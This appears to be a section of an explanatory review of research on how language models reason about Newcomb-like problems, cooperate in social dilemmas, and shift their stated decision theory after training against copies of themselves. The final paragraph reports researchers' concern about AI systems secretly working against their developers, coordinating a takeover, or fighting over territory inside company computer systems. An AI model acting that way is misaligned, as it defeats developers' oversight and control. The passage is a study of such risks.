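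This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of prizes and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it didn't learn to take one box. The problem also had no unknown probabilities, so the agent didn't need worst-case reasoning. An agent that ranked policies by ordinary expected reward would have done equally well. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a follower of EDT would take one box too, but argue that she would do so for the wrong reason and could go wrong in similar problems. The experiment confirms that comparing policies works when someone supplies a correct model of the predictor.

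Another of their experiments is more informative about the value of explicit reasoning. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the lever that is more likely to give the reward also has some chance of giving a penalty of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with ordinary Bayesian agents, which start with a definite probability that the world is risky. The table gives the median *regret*, which is how much less reward an agent is expected to get than one that knows everything about its world.

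| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | worst-case agent | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starts at 99% risky | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starts at 1% risky | 609.6 |
| 1% | worst-case agent | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starts at 1% risky | 0.4 |

All these agents reason by explicit calculation. The Bayesian agent with a badly wrong starting probability suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, against 4% for the worst-case agent. But where nearly all the worlds were safe, the worst-case agent's caution made it lose about a hundred times as much as the Bayesian agent. An engineer who builds a machine to reason explicitly still has to choose its assumptions, and in this experiment that choice mattered more than anything the machine worked out afterwards. Aryal and colleagues describe the agents as a proof of concept, limited to problems with a few outcomes and a short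 list of hypotheses.

### What language models say about Newcomb-like problems

Language models learn from text that includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem, so one can ask them about it directly. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of such questions, known as DTBench. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability, such as working out what a given theory recommends in a new case, and have correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box, and have no agreed answer. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right.

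The division matters because a model can correctly state what CDT recommends and still favour a different choice. But according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026), the 2024 study found that models that did better on the capability questions were more likely to favour one-boxing. The same was true of models that did better on general knowledge tests and in people's comparisons of their answers.

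This correlation may exist because better reasoners find the arguments for one-boxing more convincing. But the more capable models may also have learned from more of the online writing that favours one-boxing, or their developers may have trained them in ways that happen to encourage it. Popularity among experts can't be the whole explanation, since more of the philosophers in the 2009 survey favoured taking both boxes than taking one.

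Later models lean the same way. In an informal test in June 2025, every model tried chose one box in Newcomb's problem. The 2026 post repeated the test with newer models and added the smoking lesion problem. The models took one box and chose to smoke. FDT recommends both choices, but so does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence, so the answers don't identify a single theory. Both problems are also famous enough that a model could give the usual answers from memory.

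Asking models directly which decision theory is correct gives a clearer result. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) each named FDT in all 100 attempts, although Fable often added that it favoured the wider family of theories that includes FDT and UDT.

The capability questions are now too easy to separate the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. Ignorance of what a decision theory recommends in a well-specified case is probably not what prevents current models from acting on it.

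A machine that calculates also needs probabilities and preferences to put into the formula, and models do less well at supplying these. Cooper and colleagues built a second test that checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For instance, they ask one copy of a model how likely claim A is, and another copy how likely it is that A and B are both true. The second answer should never be higher than the first. Other questions compare a model's preference rankings. Even the best models fall well short of perfect consistency. The test's questions are abstract, and people are often inconsistent on such questions too, but these are also questions for which nobody can supply the numbers from data.

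Inconsistent probability estimates are a particular problem for explicit reasoning. If a model estimates the same probability as 8% in one conversation and 12% in another, and watering is worthwhile above 10%, a farm controller that relied on the model would wait the first time and water the second, even though the arithmetic would be correct both times.

All these results concern models' stated answers. A model that answers that it would take one box has no money at stake, and no predictor has examined it.

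### Whether reasoning improves what models do

Games played for points come somewhat closer to measuring behaviour. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether models cooperate less when they reason at length. The idea came from a 2012 experiment in which people who decided faster were more likely to cooperate, a finding that researchers still dispute.

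Their main test was a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common fund, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200, and if nobody does, each keeps 100. But a player gets back only 50 points from her own contribution of 100, so she ends up with 50 more by keeping her points, whatever the others do.

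OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then had it write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. With 15 steps, it contributed in only 33% of trials, and most of the drop had appeared by five or six steps. In a separate test, they had it answer, reflect on the outcomes, and answer again, which cut its cooperation rate by 57.7%.

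They also compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The table shows the percentage of 100 trials in which each model cooperated.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
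| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated even with reasoning on. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, since Li and Shirado switched it on and off in a single model. In the other pairs, the two models may also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The experiment with GPT-4o avoids this problem, and the effect there was large.

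It is harder to say whether the reasoning made the decisions better or worse, because the instructions described the points but did not give the model the goal of maximizing its own. Suppose a player values each point the others receive at a fraction w of one of her own. Contributing loses her 50 points and gives each of the other three 50, so she should contribute if w is above one third. Under EDT, even a selfish player should contribute if she is sure that the others will choose as she does, because she then expects 200 points if she contributes and 100 if she doesn't. Under CDT, a selfish player should keep her points.

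GPT-4o might therefore have stopped contributing because it noticed a mistake, or because the longer reasoning led it to assume a selfish goal. There is some sign of the second, since GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Calculating which act earns the model the most points doesn't show whether the person who wrote the prompt wanted it to count only its own points.

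Li and Shirado suggest that training models to give answers people approve of encourages cooperation, while reasoning techniques come partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They present this as a possibility and don't test it.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds in groups of four, and each player learned after every round what the others had done. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from contributions it didn't make. Over time, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate fell from about 57.5% to below 50%.

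The engineer's choice depends on how many copies she releases. One reasoning model playing with three cooperators does better than its partners, but four copies of it do much worse than four models that answer without reasoning. The same difficulty arose with the self-driving cars of Bell and colleagues, because a trial with one car couldn't show what would happen when every car behaved that way.

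These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the players had no reason to think they were dealing with copies of themselves. When a prompt does tell a model that it faces a copy, reasoning can lead it to cooperate instead. The post about Kimi K2.6, a newer relative of the model that wrote programs for Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, gives an example from the very beginning of the experiment. Kimi plays a trader at a fair who must either hold a price or slash it, and the other trader is another instance of Kimi with the same instructions. Kimi first works out that slashing is better whatever the other does, then notices that the other trader will reason in the same way. It goes back and forth several times and finally holds its price. With less reasoning, it might well have stopped at the first step. This is only one transcript, but it shows that longer reasoning doesn't always lead to defection.

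### Training a model against copies of itself

The Kimi experiment tested whether training in such games also changes a model's stated decision theory. In the basic game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. The researchers wrote 32 scenarios with this structure, some with a higher reward for defecting alone. They kept terms such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory" out of the scenarios, but Kimi still reliably recognised the problem.

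For each scenario, they sampled 16 answers and gave each the average number of points that its choice would earn against the other 15. They then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose Kimi cooperates 90% of the time. In a large group, the scores are:

- cooperating: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8
- defecting: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- group average: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9

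The training therefore discourages cooperation and reinforces defection at any rate of cooperation, because defecting always scores exactly 1 more than cooperating. But the group's average score equals its rate of cooperation, so the average falls toward zero as the training makes defection more common.

Bell and colleagues found the same trap in Newcomb's problem, although their theorems don't cover this kind of training, which adjusts the model's tendencies directly instead of storing a value for each act. The trap results from the grading. If the researchers had compared a version of Kimi that always cooperates with one that always defects, the first would have scored 1 and the second 0, and the researchers would have reinforced cooperation. As with the overseers in Oesterheld's work on approval, how someone assigns rewards can matter more than any theory the agent holds.

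After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 24 of DTBench's attitude questions, it switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and on 2 it switched the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas with copies. The others involved predictors, larger groups and abstract principles, so the change spread well beyond the kind of game Kimi had played. Kimi still answered almost 90% of the capability questions correctly, which suggests that the training changed its opinions more than its understanding.

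Defecting against a copy isn't always a sign of CDT, however. The researchers point out that EDT's advice depends on what the model believes about its own habits. If it is sure that it either always cooperates or always defects, but doesn't know which, its own choice tells it what its copy will do. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 0. But suppose it thinks that every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, and if it defects, with probability 1/3:

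- cooperating: 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- defecting: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

So EDT recommends defecting. It also recommends defecting for a model that has measured its own rate exactly, because such a model would learn nothing from its choice. One reader who favours FDT thought FDT should probably recommend defection in this set-up too. Someone who watched only Kimi's moves couldn't tell which theory, if any, it was following.

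Kimi's statements aren't a reliable guide either. Before the training, it never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterward it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts. The researchers also asked whether LessWrong, the online forum where UDT and FDT developed, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game. The forum's users mostly favour cooperation, so a model with a settled view should give the same answer to both questions, but the trained Kimi answered no in all 20 attempts. In its written reasoning, it returned to the view that cooperation is rational. Mentioning the forum seems to have been enough to bring back the arguments it had otherwise stopped using.

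Training therefore moved Kimi's choices and its stated theory in the same direction, but measuring one does not replace measuring the other. An engineer who wants to know how a model will treat its copies has to test it in situations like those it will face, and vary the wording. Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's stated acceptance of FDT is no substitute for such a test. Even Kimi's choices had no consequences outside the experiment, since the points were used only to train the model.

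The researchers designed the training to produce the effect as easily as possible, and they doubt that any developer would train a commercial model on games so close to the prisoner's dilemma. In more ordinary training with several agents, the pressure toward CDT might be much weaker, but there could also be much more training. Further training might also easily reverse the effect. The researchers don't know how large the effect would be in practice, and propose that one team try to produce it under realistic conditions while another tries to prevent it.

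A developer who could choose a model's attitude would still have to decide which to prefer. The researchers note that AI systems secretly working against their developers might find it harder to coordinate some kinds of takeover if they followed CDT. But the researchers worry that CDT agents would be more likely to fight one another over territory inside a company's computer systems, and would overlook ways of cooperating that could prevent the worst outcomes.
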